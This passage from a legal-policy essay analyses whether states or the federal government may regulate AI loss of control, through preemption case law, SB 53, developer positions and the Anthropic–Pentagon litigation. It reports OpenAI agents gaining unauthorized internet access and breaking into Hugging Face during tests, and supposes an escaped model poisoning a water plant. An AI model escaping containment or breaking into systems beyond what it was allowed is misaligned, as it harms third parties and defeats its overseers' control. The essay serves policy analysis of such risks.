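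The argument about China combines economics with security, since a lead in AI has military value. It mainly concerns how strict the rules should be, because an expensive testing requirement that slowed American companies would slow them just as much whether a state or Congress imposed it. Ball and Rozenshtein add that Congress can't safely wait to see whether state laws become too burdensome, because companies make investment decisions years in advance. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, agrees that early regulation can lock an industry into a bad path, but observes that the state AI laws in effect at the time placed no significant burden on developers.

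### Would California govern everyone?

Ball and Rozenshtein think the most fundamental problem with state regulation is that one state's view of acceptable risk may not match the country's. Most leading laboratories are in California, so its legislature could decide what risk is acceptable for people who have no vote there. Frazier puts the same idea in constitutional terms. He argues that the states are equals, and that at the founding Virginia had about a fifth of the population but no more right than Delaware to steer national affairs.

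The complaint has force as a democratic argument, and it applies whether or not loss of control is a security matter. It is a weaker legal argument against California than against other states, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. A state normally has authority over dangerous work inside its borders, even if the effects reach other states. Frazier's objection to laws that reach beyond state borders is stronger when Illinois requires audits of a company whose laboratories are all in California.

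Ball and Rozenshtein want a national debate in Congress to settle the question, but Congress has not passed a law. Until it does, any decisions California doesn't make are left mostly to the companies. Lehane acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Someone in Ohio can't vote for California's legislators, but leaving the decisions to OpenAI wouldn't give that person a vote, since no voter elects its executives.

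The effects outside the state don't show whether California would regulate too much or too little. Ball and Rozenshtein fear that it would be too cautious and delay technology that other Americans want. The previous section gave a reason to expect too little regulation, since most of the damage from a catastrophe could fall outside California. Either mistake would be a good reason for Congress to set a national rule, but neither would justify removing California's rule before Congress does so.

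### The argument for state authority

In the same form, the state argument also has four premises:

1. Protecting residents from injury is the core of the police power.
2. A harm does not leave that power by being large.
3. A federal interest alone does not displace state law.
4. No federal safety statute yet does the work of the state laws.

If these claims are true, states may regulate loss of control until Congress displaces their laws. This is a more modest claim than Frazier's conclusion that states have no such authority, because it requires only that they share it with the federal government.

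The premise about injury to residents has support on both sides. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a state's case is strongest when an issue is local and concerns residents' health, safety and welfare. Forty state attorneys general from both parties made the same argument in May 2025, when they urged Congress to reject the moratorium. They said it would leave residents unprotected and would not replace the state laws with a federal scheme.

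The same rule of thumb can count against the states. Bullock thinks the federal government has the better case where an issue concerns interstate commerce or national security, and he thinks frontier AI development is largely interstate commerce. He writes that the federal government would ideally be its main regulator. A defender of state law can accept all of this and still argue that if an escaped model shuts down a hospital in Chicago, the injuries are local even though the market for AI is national.

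Governor Gavin Newsom of California defended the idea that states may deal with very large dangers when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He thought the bill was poorly designed, but in his veto message he disagreed with people who believed that California had no role in regulating the national-security implications of AI. He added that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act, and a year later he signed SB 53.

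The best argument against him is that a state's mistakes become more serious as the danger grows. If California's officials overlook a flaw in a company's safety framework, people in Ohio could die. But those people would also be at risk if no California officials were checking. A state that might be unable to respond to a catastrophe or pay for it, as the previous section explained, can still try to prevent one. Cities in earthquake zones enforce building codes even though they couldn't pay for the damage from a major earthquake.

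The premise that a federal interest alone does not displace state law is the opposite of Frazier's claim about exclusivity, so the arguments against his claim support the premise. The main difficulty for the premise is foreign-affairs preemption, the doctrine under which courts occasionally set aside state laws that interfere with foreign relations. Most of the state laws set aside on this ground dealt with foreign governments or with events and people abroad. SB 53 imposes duties on companies that develop frontier models and does not single out any foreign country. A state law that regulated exports of models to China would be much easier to attack.

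The premise that no federal statute addresses AI loss of control is true today, but it is temporary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, studied earlier technologies and found that when Congress preempts state law, it usually puts a federal rule in its place. Bullock mentions an exception, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which cut back federal regulation of airlines and also stopped states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". But states kept many other laws that affect airlines, including those on lost luggage and airport zoning.

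The federal government is arguably already acting on AI safety without a statute on the subject, most clearly in the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 described earlier. The Commerce Department caused the suspension on June 12, 2026, by using its power over exports to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Bullock considers the legal basis questionable and criticizes the lack of any fair procedure for the company. The order does not substitute for SB 53, because it did not require any developer to keep its models under control.

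### What the White House would leave to the states

The White House's March framework recommends preserving the states' "traditional police powers" to enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users. These are laws, such as negligence law, that apply to everyone and don't single out AI. This concession is hard to reconcile with exclusive federal authority.

In the water-plant example from the previous section, the poisoned residents could therefore still sue the developer for negligence, and a state jury would decide whether the company had tested its model with reasonable care. If loss of control were a defense matter reserved for the federal government, that verdict would intrude on federal authority as much as a state regulation would. The White House evidently does not see loss of control that way, which suggests that its real objection is to a particular kind of state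 law.

A defender of the framework could reply that a jury only decides who pays for an accident, whereas a legislature tells every laboratory in advance how to work. But companies change their behavior to avoid verdicts, and the Supreme Court has treated some tort claims as regulations, as in the airbag case *Geier*. The framework is also unclear about general laws that apply to development. A negligence suit over a laboratory test would be both an ordinary tort claim, which the White House wants to preserve, and a state judgment about how to develop AI, which it arguably wants to prevent.

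The other limits in these proposals would give a developer little protection if a model escaped from a laboratory by itself. The White House would stop states from punishing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. Ball and Rozenshtein would have courts presume that users are responsible for how they use a model, unless someone shows otherwise. Both rules concern people who misuse AI, and an escape of this kind involves no such person.

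Just Security's main criticism is that general laws may fail when victims need them. It argues that AI companies first tell legislators that existing law is enough, then tell judges that it doesn't cover AI. In the chatbot suits, developers have argued both that their software is not a product and that they owe users no duty of care. Victims of an escaped model would also face the gaps in tort law described in the previous section. The concession preserves real claims, but nearly all of them arise after someone has been hurt. The White House wants Congress to remove the state laws that make developers prepare for loss of control beforehand.

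### What the developers want

OpenAI has supported both state laws and federal authority. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws that could become a national standard, a process he calls "reverse federalism". He also wrote that states should not have to manage significant national security risks or make such decisions for the whole country. He wanted federal experts with access to classified systems to do the most technical reviews. The statement came out on July 15, two days after OpenAI's agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face and before the company knew about it.

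By September 9 OpenAI was asking both the federal government and the states for more regulation. In the statement on the "policy window", Lehane called for mandatory federal safety rules but wanted states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acts. He endorsed four more California bills, two of them on independent assessors and auditors of AI. He also repeated the company's California proposal to require a developer to notify an organization if a model breaks through its security and gains access to protected systems or data during development or testing. The proposal would have states regulate loss of control at the stage that the White House wants to keep them from regulating.

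Although OpenAI supports state laws, its president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that these super PACs are spending heavily for a national framework that would override state rules. An executive's donations are not company policy, but they make it harder to tell how long OpenAI's support for state laws would last if Congress offered lighter rules.

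The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) sets stricter conditions for preemption. Anthropic argues that Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. Preemption should then cover only the specific functions that Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. State tort claims would survive, and following the federal rules would not by itself be a defense in court. Anthropic lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers should have to test for, along with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

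A draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices looked weaker to many readers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would preempt some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when the risk of a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. One danger that could justify a block was that the model might evade its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company wants. The company promised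 to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The developers also disagree about individual state bills. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire outside evaluators every four months. Lehane supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation in his September statement, so OpenAI may have changed its mind or objected only to details.

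Lehane writes that frontier AI raises questions of national security and public safety, and he treats both as reasons for a federal standard. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic argues in these documents that loss of control is a defense matter and that states therefore cannot regulate it. The companies have an interest in facing one set of rules instead of fifty, and they can pursue it without that constitutional argument.

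### One hazard with both aspects

A middle position is that loss of control is a matter of both security and safety, so the federal government and the states both have a claim to authority over it. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock draws a comparison with airport noise, which affects interstate commerce, because most airlines fly between states, and also the health and comfort of people who live near runways. Nobody could have divided authority over airport noise sensibly a few years after the invention of the airplane, because modern airports did not exist. Courts, Congress, local governments and federal agencies worked out the division over decades.

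Bullock accepts most of the practical case for federal leadership on AI. He thinks the country could realistically trust only the federal government with very complex, high-stakes security work, and that the government should start building the capacity now. But he rejects the idea that states should therefore stop regulating AI. He proposes that Congress preempt only the kinds of state law that it replaces with federal law. For example, if Congress required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, it could preempt state laws that require the same thing while leaving state rules on self-driving cars alone.

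Ball had moved toward a similar trade by 2025. His proposal, as Bullock describes it, would create federal transparency duties for developers and, in return, preempt four categories of state law for three years. Bullock thought one category was too broad and suggested that two years might be better, since ChatGPT was only three years old. By then they disagreed mainly about how much to preempt and for how long.

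The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Homes began to get electric power in the 1880s, but Congress did not divide authority over interstate electricity sales until 1935. In 2026, OpenAI's agents went from their first unauthorized internet access to a major break-in within two months. If a very large failure comes before governments have finished negotiating, they will have to improvise. Bullock also worries about this, and expects that without a statute, security agencies will handle dangerous models case by case, as the Commerce Department did in June.

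Treating loss of control as both a national-security matter and a product-safety harm doesn't determine whether federal or state authority prevails when they conflict. Suppose a federal agency wanted a company to continue a classified test of a model's hacking skills, and a state court ordered the company to stop because the model had already escaped once. A federal statute requiring the test would override the court's order. If the agency had only made a request, as the NSA reportedly did over cryptography, the company would probably have to obey the court.

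## What courts do with each label when Congress has not spoken

No court is known to have ruled on whether a state may regulate AI loss of control. A judge deciding the question would work from older cases about pacemakers, military contractors and Cold War inheritances. Most of those results depended on whether a particular federal rule overrode state law, although lawyers cite the cases for what they suggest about safety or security in general.

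### Pacemakers, catheters and drugs

If a judge regards a state law as a safety law, the judge normally presumes that federal law does not preempt it. *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), a dispute over grain warehouses in Illinois, established this presumption. Illinois still lost most of that case because the presumption was overcome by a clear federal statute that gave the secretary of agriculture exclusive authority over federally licensed warehouses.

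Lora Lohr, a Florida woman, needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker failed. Federal law barred states from setting requirements for medical devices that differed from the federal ones or added to them. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court still let her sue the manufacturer under Florida law. It read this restriction narrowly, partly because health and safety had long been state concerns. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also found only that the pacemaker was equivalent to older ones already on sale, without deciding that its design was safe. That check took about 20 hours on average.

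Charles Riegel and his wife sued the same company after one of its balloon catheters burst while his doctor was inflating it in a blocked artery. The FDA had put the catheter through its most thorough review, which averages 1,200 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that the preemption clause that had not blocked Lohr's suit did bar the Riegels', because a verdict for them would have imposed a different requirement from the one the agency had approved. In *Geier*, the airbag case, the Court barred the lawsuit because it conflicted with a deliberate choice by regulators, even though the statute's preemption clause did not cover it. Both cases were clearly about product safety, and in both, federal law overrode state law.

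*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows how far the presumption can go when the federal agency has been less definite. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but the Court upheld her jury verdict because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The company argued that the presumption should not apply to a subject the federal government had regulated for a century. In an apparent retreat from *Locke*, the oil-tanker case, the Court replied that the presumption depends on the history of state regulation, not on the absence of federal regulation.

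For frontier AI, the two Medtronic cases are probably the best guide. CAISI's voluntary tests look more like the FDA's quick check of Lohr's pacemaker than its long review of Riegel's catheter, since the center doesn't certify that a developer can keep its model under control. If Congress created a federal approval process as thorough as the one for catheters, developers could argue that it displaced state lawsuits, and calling loss of control a safety matter would not protect those lawsuits. Lawyers would also argue about whether the relevant history under *Wyeth* is the states' centuries of regulating dangerous businesses or their year or two of regulating AI models.

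### State laws that lost to security or foreign affairs

When a subject belongs to the federal government, a milder conflict with federal policy than usual can be enough to displace state law. Justice Samuel Alito explained why in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a wounded soldier's suit against a military contractor. He wrote that the presumption against preemption exists out of respect for the states, so it does not apply in an exclusively federal field.

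Pennsylvania had sentenced Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organizer in Pittsburgh, to 20 years in prison for sedition against the United States. In *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Congress had occupied the field, so the state could not prosecute him for that crime. The Court reasoned that Congress had passed three statutes on subversion since 1940, that the federal interest was dominant, and that local prosecutions might interfere with federal ones. It added that states could still protect themselves against sabotage and violence. *Nelson* strongly supports federal control of security matters, but a judge would need comparable federal statutes to apply it to AI, and Congress has not passed any.

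*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) goes further, because the Court set aside a state law without relying on any statute or treaty. An Oregon woman had died without a will, and her heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if, among other conditions, they would receive the property without their government confiscating it; otherwise the state kept it. The Court found that state judges had used such rules to pass judgment on communist governments, which intruded on foreign affairs. The Justice Department had told the Court that it did not contend the Oregon law unduly interfered with foreign relations. *Zschernig* remains the only case in which the Supreme Court has struck down a state law based on the foreign-affairs power alone.

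In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court could rely on an actual federal policy. California required insurers doing business there to disclose details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could find unpaid claims. Meanwhile, President Clinton made an agreement with Germany under which companies would pay into a voluntary fund. The Court held 5–4 that California's pressure on the companies conflicted with the president's policy. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the agreement did not mention disclosure.

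The California law in *Garamendi* required companies to publish information, so of the laws discussed here it is the closest in form to SB 53. In a footnote, the Court suggested that when a state acts within its traditional responsibilities, a court should look for a conflict with federal policy, and that the stronger the state's interest, the clearer the conflict must be. But a court might set a law aside without finding any conflict if the state is simply taking a position on foreign policy, with no serious claim to be acting within those responsibilities.

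The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the second part of that footnote in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012). A California statute gave heirs of Armenian genocide victims extra time to sue insurers. All eleven judges agreed that federal power over foreign affairs displaced the statute. They thought its real purpose was to help a particular group of foreign victims and take a political position on the genocide, although California described it as insurance regulation.

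*Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022) has the broadest language about defense. Le Roy Torres, a state trooper and Army reservist, came home from Iraq with damaged lungs, and Texas refused to give him a different job. He sued under a federal law that protects returning service members. Texas claimed the immunity states usually have from such suits, but the Court held, five to four, that the states had given it up when they joined the Union. As Alito noted in *Hencely*, the Court in *Torres* found "a complete delegation of authority" over the common defense in the Constitution. But Torres relied on a law Congress had passed, so his case doesn't establish what happens when Congress has passed nothing.

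Unlike the frontier AI acts, the laws in *Zschernig*, *Garamendi* and *Movsesian* all targeted foreign governments or wrongs committed abroad. The Massachusetts law in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) did too. It penalized companies for doing business with Burma, and the Supreme Court struck it down because Congress had imposed its own sanctions.

### Limits on the security argument

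In three other cases, the federal government's lawyers or its supporters lost even though a treaty, an international judgment or a federal enforcement program supported their position.

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murdering two girls. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts in a memorandum to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the memorandum bound Texas, which executed him that August.

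In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court confirmed that a president cannot turn a policy into law for the states by memorandum, even to meet a treaty obligation, and President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws has no treaty behind it. The Court also described *Garamendi* and similar cases as part of a narrow practice in which presidents settle private claims against foreign governments and companies. A judge who took that description seriously would seldom apply *Garamendi* to a domestic safety rule.

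In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, under the federal ban on chemical weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the friend burned her thumb. All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six of them reasoned that Congress would have to be much clearer before a court treated a local assault as chemical warfare. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that breaks into one company's website. *Bond* would not stop Congress from covering such a break-in with a clear statute, however, because the ruling limits only how courts read federal statutes.

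In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Kansas had convicted three men of fraud and identity theft for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took restaurant jobs. The men, who did not have permission to work in the United States, argued that immigration enforcement belongs to federal officials, who might prefer to handle such workers differently. The Court upheld the convictions, five to four, because only the Constitution or a valid statute can displace state law, not a possible clash with federal priorities. Alito wrote this opinion too, and in *Hencely* he repeated that a vague federal interest is not enough.

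### Lawsuits against contractors and oil companies

A verdict under state law can also affect a federal interest. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed during a training exercise, and the pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer under state law, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, although the military's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about.

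*Hencely* tested how far that protection extends. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. He worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, under a military policy of hiring Afghans. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Army investigators found that Fluor's supervisors had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need, which he used to build the bomb, and had left him unescorted for nearly an hour. Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. A federal appeals court threw out the suit, holding that state tort law does not apply in wartime to contractors who take part in combat activities under military command.

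In April 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the plaintiff complains about, and that the Army had told Fluor to supervise its workers, not to neglect them. He compared the case to a contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its design. A supplier can fulfill such a contract while taking the care that state law requires.

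Fluor and the federal government also argued that the Constitution's assignment of the war powers barred the suit even without *Boyle*. Thomas found no basis for this argument in the text or in precedent. He cited an 1804 case in which a Navy captain had to pay for a Danish ship he had seized on orders, and a Second World War case in which Pennsylvania's milk prices applied to milk sold to soldiers on a military base. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* summarizes the ruling as holding that the exclusive federal war powers do not preempt every state tort claim that arises in a war zone.

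*Hencely* is the most important recent precedent on the argument that security is exclusively federal. An enemy fighter caused the injuries on a military base during a war. If the security label did not displace South Carolina's negligence law there, it is hard to see how it would displace California's after an accident in a company's own laboratory. The best reply is Alito's dissent, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined. He feared that Fluor would blame the military, so a jury would have to judge wartime decisions and officers would have to testify about them. An AI trial could raise the same problem if a security agency had helped plan the test.

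Suppose the NSA hired a developer to measure a model's hacking skills and specified that the safeguards be off. The developer could plausibly rely on *Boyle* if the model escaped because the safeguards were off, but would be in Fluor's position if the model escaped because the developer ignored the contract's containment rules. OpenAI has not claimed that any agency ordered its July tests, so it would probably have no such defense.

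The climate cases give developers a different argument, based on the size and spread of the harm. In 2018 New York City sued five oil companies for the cost of protecting itself against rising seas. In *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021), a federal appeals court in New York rejected the suit. It held that one state's tort law could not govern harm from worldwide emissions. It also held that the Clean Air Act had displaced any federal claim over domestic emissions, and that damages for emissions abroad would interfere with foreign policy.

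Colorado's Supreme Court disagreed in a similar case. The city and county of Boulder sued Suncor Energy and ExxonMobil in April 2018, and in May 2025 the court ruled five to two that federal law did not preempt their claims, according to Legal Planet, an environmental law blog. On February 23, 2026, the US Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling. Amy Howe of SCOTUSblog reported that the companies had relied on both federal environmental statutes and the federal government's power over foreign policy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) describes foreign-affairs preemption as controversial and "mostly moribund", so the justices may revive the doctrine or weaken it further.

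Suncor's broadest argument would matter for AI even if the Court never mentioned foreign affairs. According to the National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*, the company argues that the Constitution does not let a single state's law resolve an "inherently interstate dispute". The White House's March framework describes AI development in almost the same words, and AI developers would certainly cite the argument if the Court accepted it. They would still have to address an important difference in tracing harm to its source. Nearly everyone contributes to climate change, so no court can trace a flood in Boulder to one company's fuel, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July intrusion to one company's tests.

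In September 2025, the Justice Department supported the oil companies by arguing that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*, the Environmental Protection Agency rescinded its earlier finding on greenhouse gases under that act in February 2026. It may be harder to argue that a statute occupies a field after the agency in charge has largely withdrawn from it. An attempt to preempt state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones would face a similar difficulty.

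Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* estimates that the Court will decide the Boulder case before July 2027. The Court scheduled the case for the start of its October 2026 term. It also told the parties to address whether it has jurisdiction, since Colorado's courts have not issued a final judgment. If it lacks jurisdiction, the justices could dismiss the case without ruling on preemption, and the rulings from New York and Colorado would both stand.

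### Testing a safety plan and a jury verdict

*Garamendi* and *Movsesian* together give a judge four questions to ask about a state law challenged on foreign-affairs grounds. The table applies them to a state duty to publish a safety plan, such as the one in SB 53, and to a negligence verdict for the residents in the water-plant example.

| Question | Duty to publish a safety plan | Negligence verdict |
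|---|---|---|
| Is the law's real purpose a traditional state responsibility? | Probably yes | Yes |
| Does it affect foreign affairs more than incidentally? | Probably not | No, if everyone involved is American |
| Does it conflict with a clear federal foreign policy? | Not at present | Not at present |
| If it did, how strong would the state's interest be? | Fairly strong | Very strong |

Under *Movsesian*, a court can strike down a state law without finding a conflict only if the law fails both of the first two questions. SB 53's duty to publish should pass the question about purpose. The judges in *Movsesian* doubted California's claim that it was regulating insurance because the statute covered only one group of victims and one historical wrong. SB 53 covers every large frontier developer, whatever its nationality, and the harms it describes are deaths, injuries and property damage.

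A challenger would have some evidence of another purpose. The act covers weapons of mass destruction, and Governor Newsom defended a state role in national security in his 2024 veto message. But states have long punished people who make bombs and poisons, and *Nelson* left them free to guard against sabotage. A lawmaker can also care about security without taking a position on foreign policy.

The effect on foreign affairs also looks incidental. No state official has to evaluate a foreign government, as the probate judges did in *Zschernig*. The federal government might reasonably object if an American company's published safety plan revealed something useful to engineers in China, but developers may redact material to protect national security, which removes most of that objection.

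The answer could change on the question of conflict. President Trump's policy of light regulation appears in an executive order and in recommendations to Congress, both addressed to Americans. Officials also say that state rules could help China, and in *Garamendi* the Court paid attention to letters in which federal officials objected to California's law. But those officials were explaining a policy that the president had already written into an agreement with Germany. Without such an agreement, a challenger to a state rule would be relying on the kind of federal preference that failed in *Garcia*.

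Suppose the United States and China agreed to exchange reports on escaped models in confidence, and the president promised that American companies would not have to publish their containment methods. A state law requiring them to publish those methods would closely resemble the one in *Garamendi*. The judge would have to weigh the state's interest in public safety, which is stronger than California's interest in insurance policies sold in prewar Europe. The court could still strike down the state law, but probably only the part that conflicts with federal policy. The state's rules on reporting injuries to its own officials would be much more likely to survive.

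The verdict for the residents is easier to defend. Negligence law applies to everyone, compensates people for injuries inside the state, and does not address foreign policy. The case would be harder if a foreign intelligence service found the escaped model and used it to poison the town. The jury might then have to decide whether that government was responsible, and some of the evidence could be classified. Foreign-affairs preemption probably still would not apply, because a finding about who broke into one water plant is much narrower than the general judgments about communism that troubled the Court in *Zschernig*. But the federal government could invoke the state-secrets privilege to withhold evidence, which might end the lawsuit even without preemption.

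*Movsesian* binds federal courts in California but not in New York or Illinois. A developer challenging a frontier law on foreign-affairs grounds might therefore prefer to sue in New York, where the appeals court that dismissed the city's climate case has been more willing to consider foreign policy.

### What the Justice Department has argued

The Department of Justice created its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general told it to challenge state AI laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal regulations, or are "otherwise unlawful". Like the president's order, her memorandum mentions national security only as a benefit of American leadership in AI. A national-security challenge could fit under "otherwise unlawful", but she did not name national security as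 a ground for suing.

Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block Colorado's AI Act, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in areas like hiring and lending. xAI made four constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Justice Department relied only on equal protection when it moved to join the suit on April 24. The department argued that the act forced companies to discriminate by making them answerable for unequal results, and also permitted discrimination by exempting systems meant to increase diversity.

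Security came up only outside the legal claims. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, said the act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias". He was concerned about the quality of American AI, not about losing control of it. Cooper and colleagues note that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, although they think the same presidential order could well have led to the intervention. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered the company's request to block it, then replaced the act before any ruling.

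As far as public reports show, the department has never invoked national security to challenge a frontier safety law. This is weak evidence of what a court would decide, since the department may have had other priorities, but it is better evidence of how strong the department thinks the argument is. California's act has been in force since January, so a task force lawyer who thought the Constitution already reserved the subject for the federal government would have had an obvious law to challenge.

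The argument is also less attractive after *Hencely*. In that case, the department told the justices that the structure of the Constitution barred state tort suits arising from a combat zone, and only three agreed. The department would now be asking a lower court to accept a similar theory for a software company in San Francisco.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Courts have ruled on the security label in one AI dispute, although it did not involve state law. In late 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency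 to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security but wrote that invoking it is "not a blank check" to punish critics. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Lin also found that officials had not behaved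 as if they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services, and soon afterward the department was still negotiating a contract.

A month later, two of three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. He cited the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing things that government users asked for, and a recent disagreement over a military operation abroad, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. He found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favored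 regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that she had called the designation an overreach at the May hearing, while the other two judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth.

The courts weighed some of the same facts very differently. Lin looked closely at an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas counted refusals to government users as support for the designation. Lin also stressed that Anthropic could not access the military's version of Claude to enforce its policy, while Katsas was more concerned with what the company puts into a model before delivery.

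The rulings don't formally contradict each other, because the statutes differ. The government told the appeals court the same thing, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the courts clearly differed in how much they deferred to the government. The appeals court had already shown its view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order.

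Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes that courts choose between the two approaches by deferring to officials when they use real expertise, but not when their stated reason is a cover for another one. This rule would favor a security agency that had tested a model and found it uncontrollable. It would be much less help to officials who applied the security label to a state law they had already attacked for economic and political reasons.

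Even the appeals court's generous deference would not carry over easily to a preemption case. In the case before it, Congress had given the department explicit power to exclude risky suppliers, and the department was deciding what to buy for itself. No statute gives a federal official the power to bar a state from regulating AI safety. The Supreme Court has also disagreed with the executive in preemption cases. It struck down Oregon's inheritance rule although the Justice Department saw no serious problem with it, and it let Hencely sue although the Justice Department did see a serious problem.

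The appeals court's ruling may matter more for how judges classify loss of control. The majority accepted that a model can be a national-security risk because its user cannot count on it to obey, even without a foreign enemy. Claude's refusals were not loss of control in the usual sense, since Anthropic had intended the restrictions. A model that disobeyed its developer as well as its user would presumably worry the same judges more. A federal agency could therefore probably persuade them that an uncontrollable model in its own systems is a security matter. It would still need separate authority to stop California from treating the same model as a danger to the public.

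Some of the strongest supporters of federal authority over AI opposed the government here. Rozenshtein and Ball, who want Congress to preempt state AI safety laws, each supported Anthropic in briefs to the appeals court. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. They can consistently want national rules for AI without wanting officials alone to decide what counts as a security risk.

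On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

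## Nuclear power: a hazard divided between federal regulators and state law

Nuclear power is an example of Congress legislating on a hazard that concerns both security and safety. The technology came out of a secret wartime weapons program, and an accident at a reactor, as at a chemical plant, can injure people nearby. Congress assigned a federal agency to regulate reactor safety but left much of the law on compensation to the states. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines.

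### From federal monopoly to licensed industry

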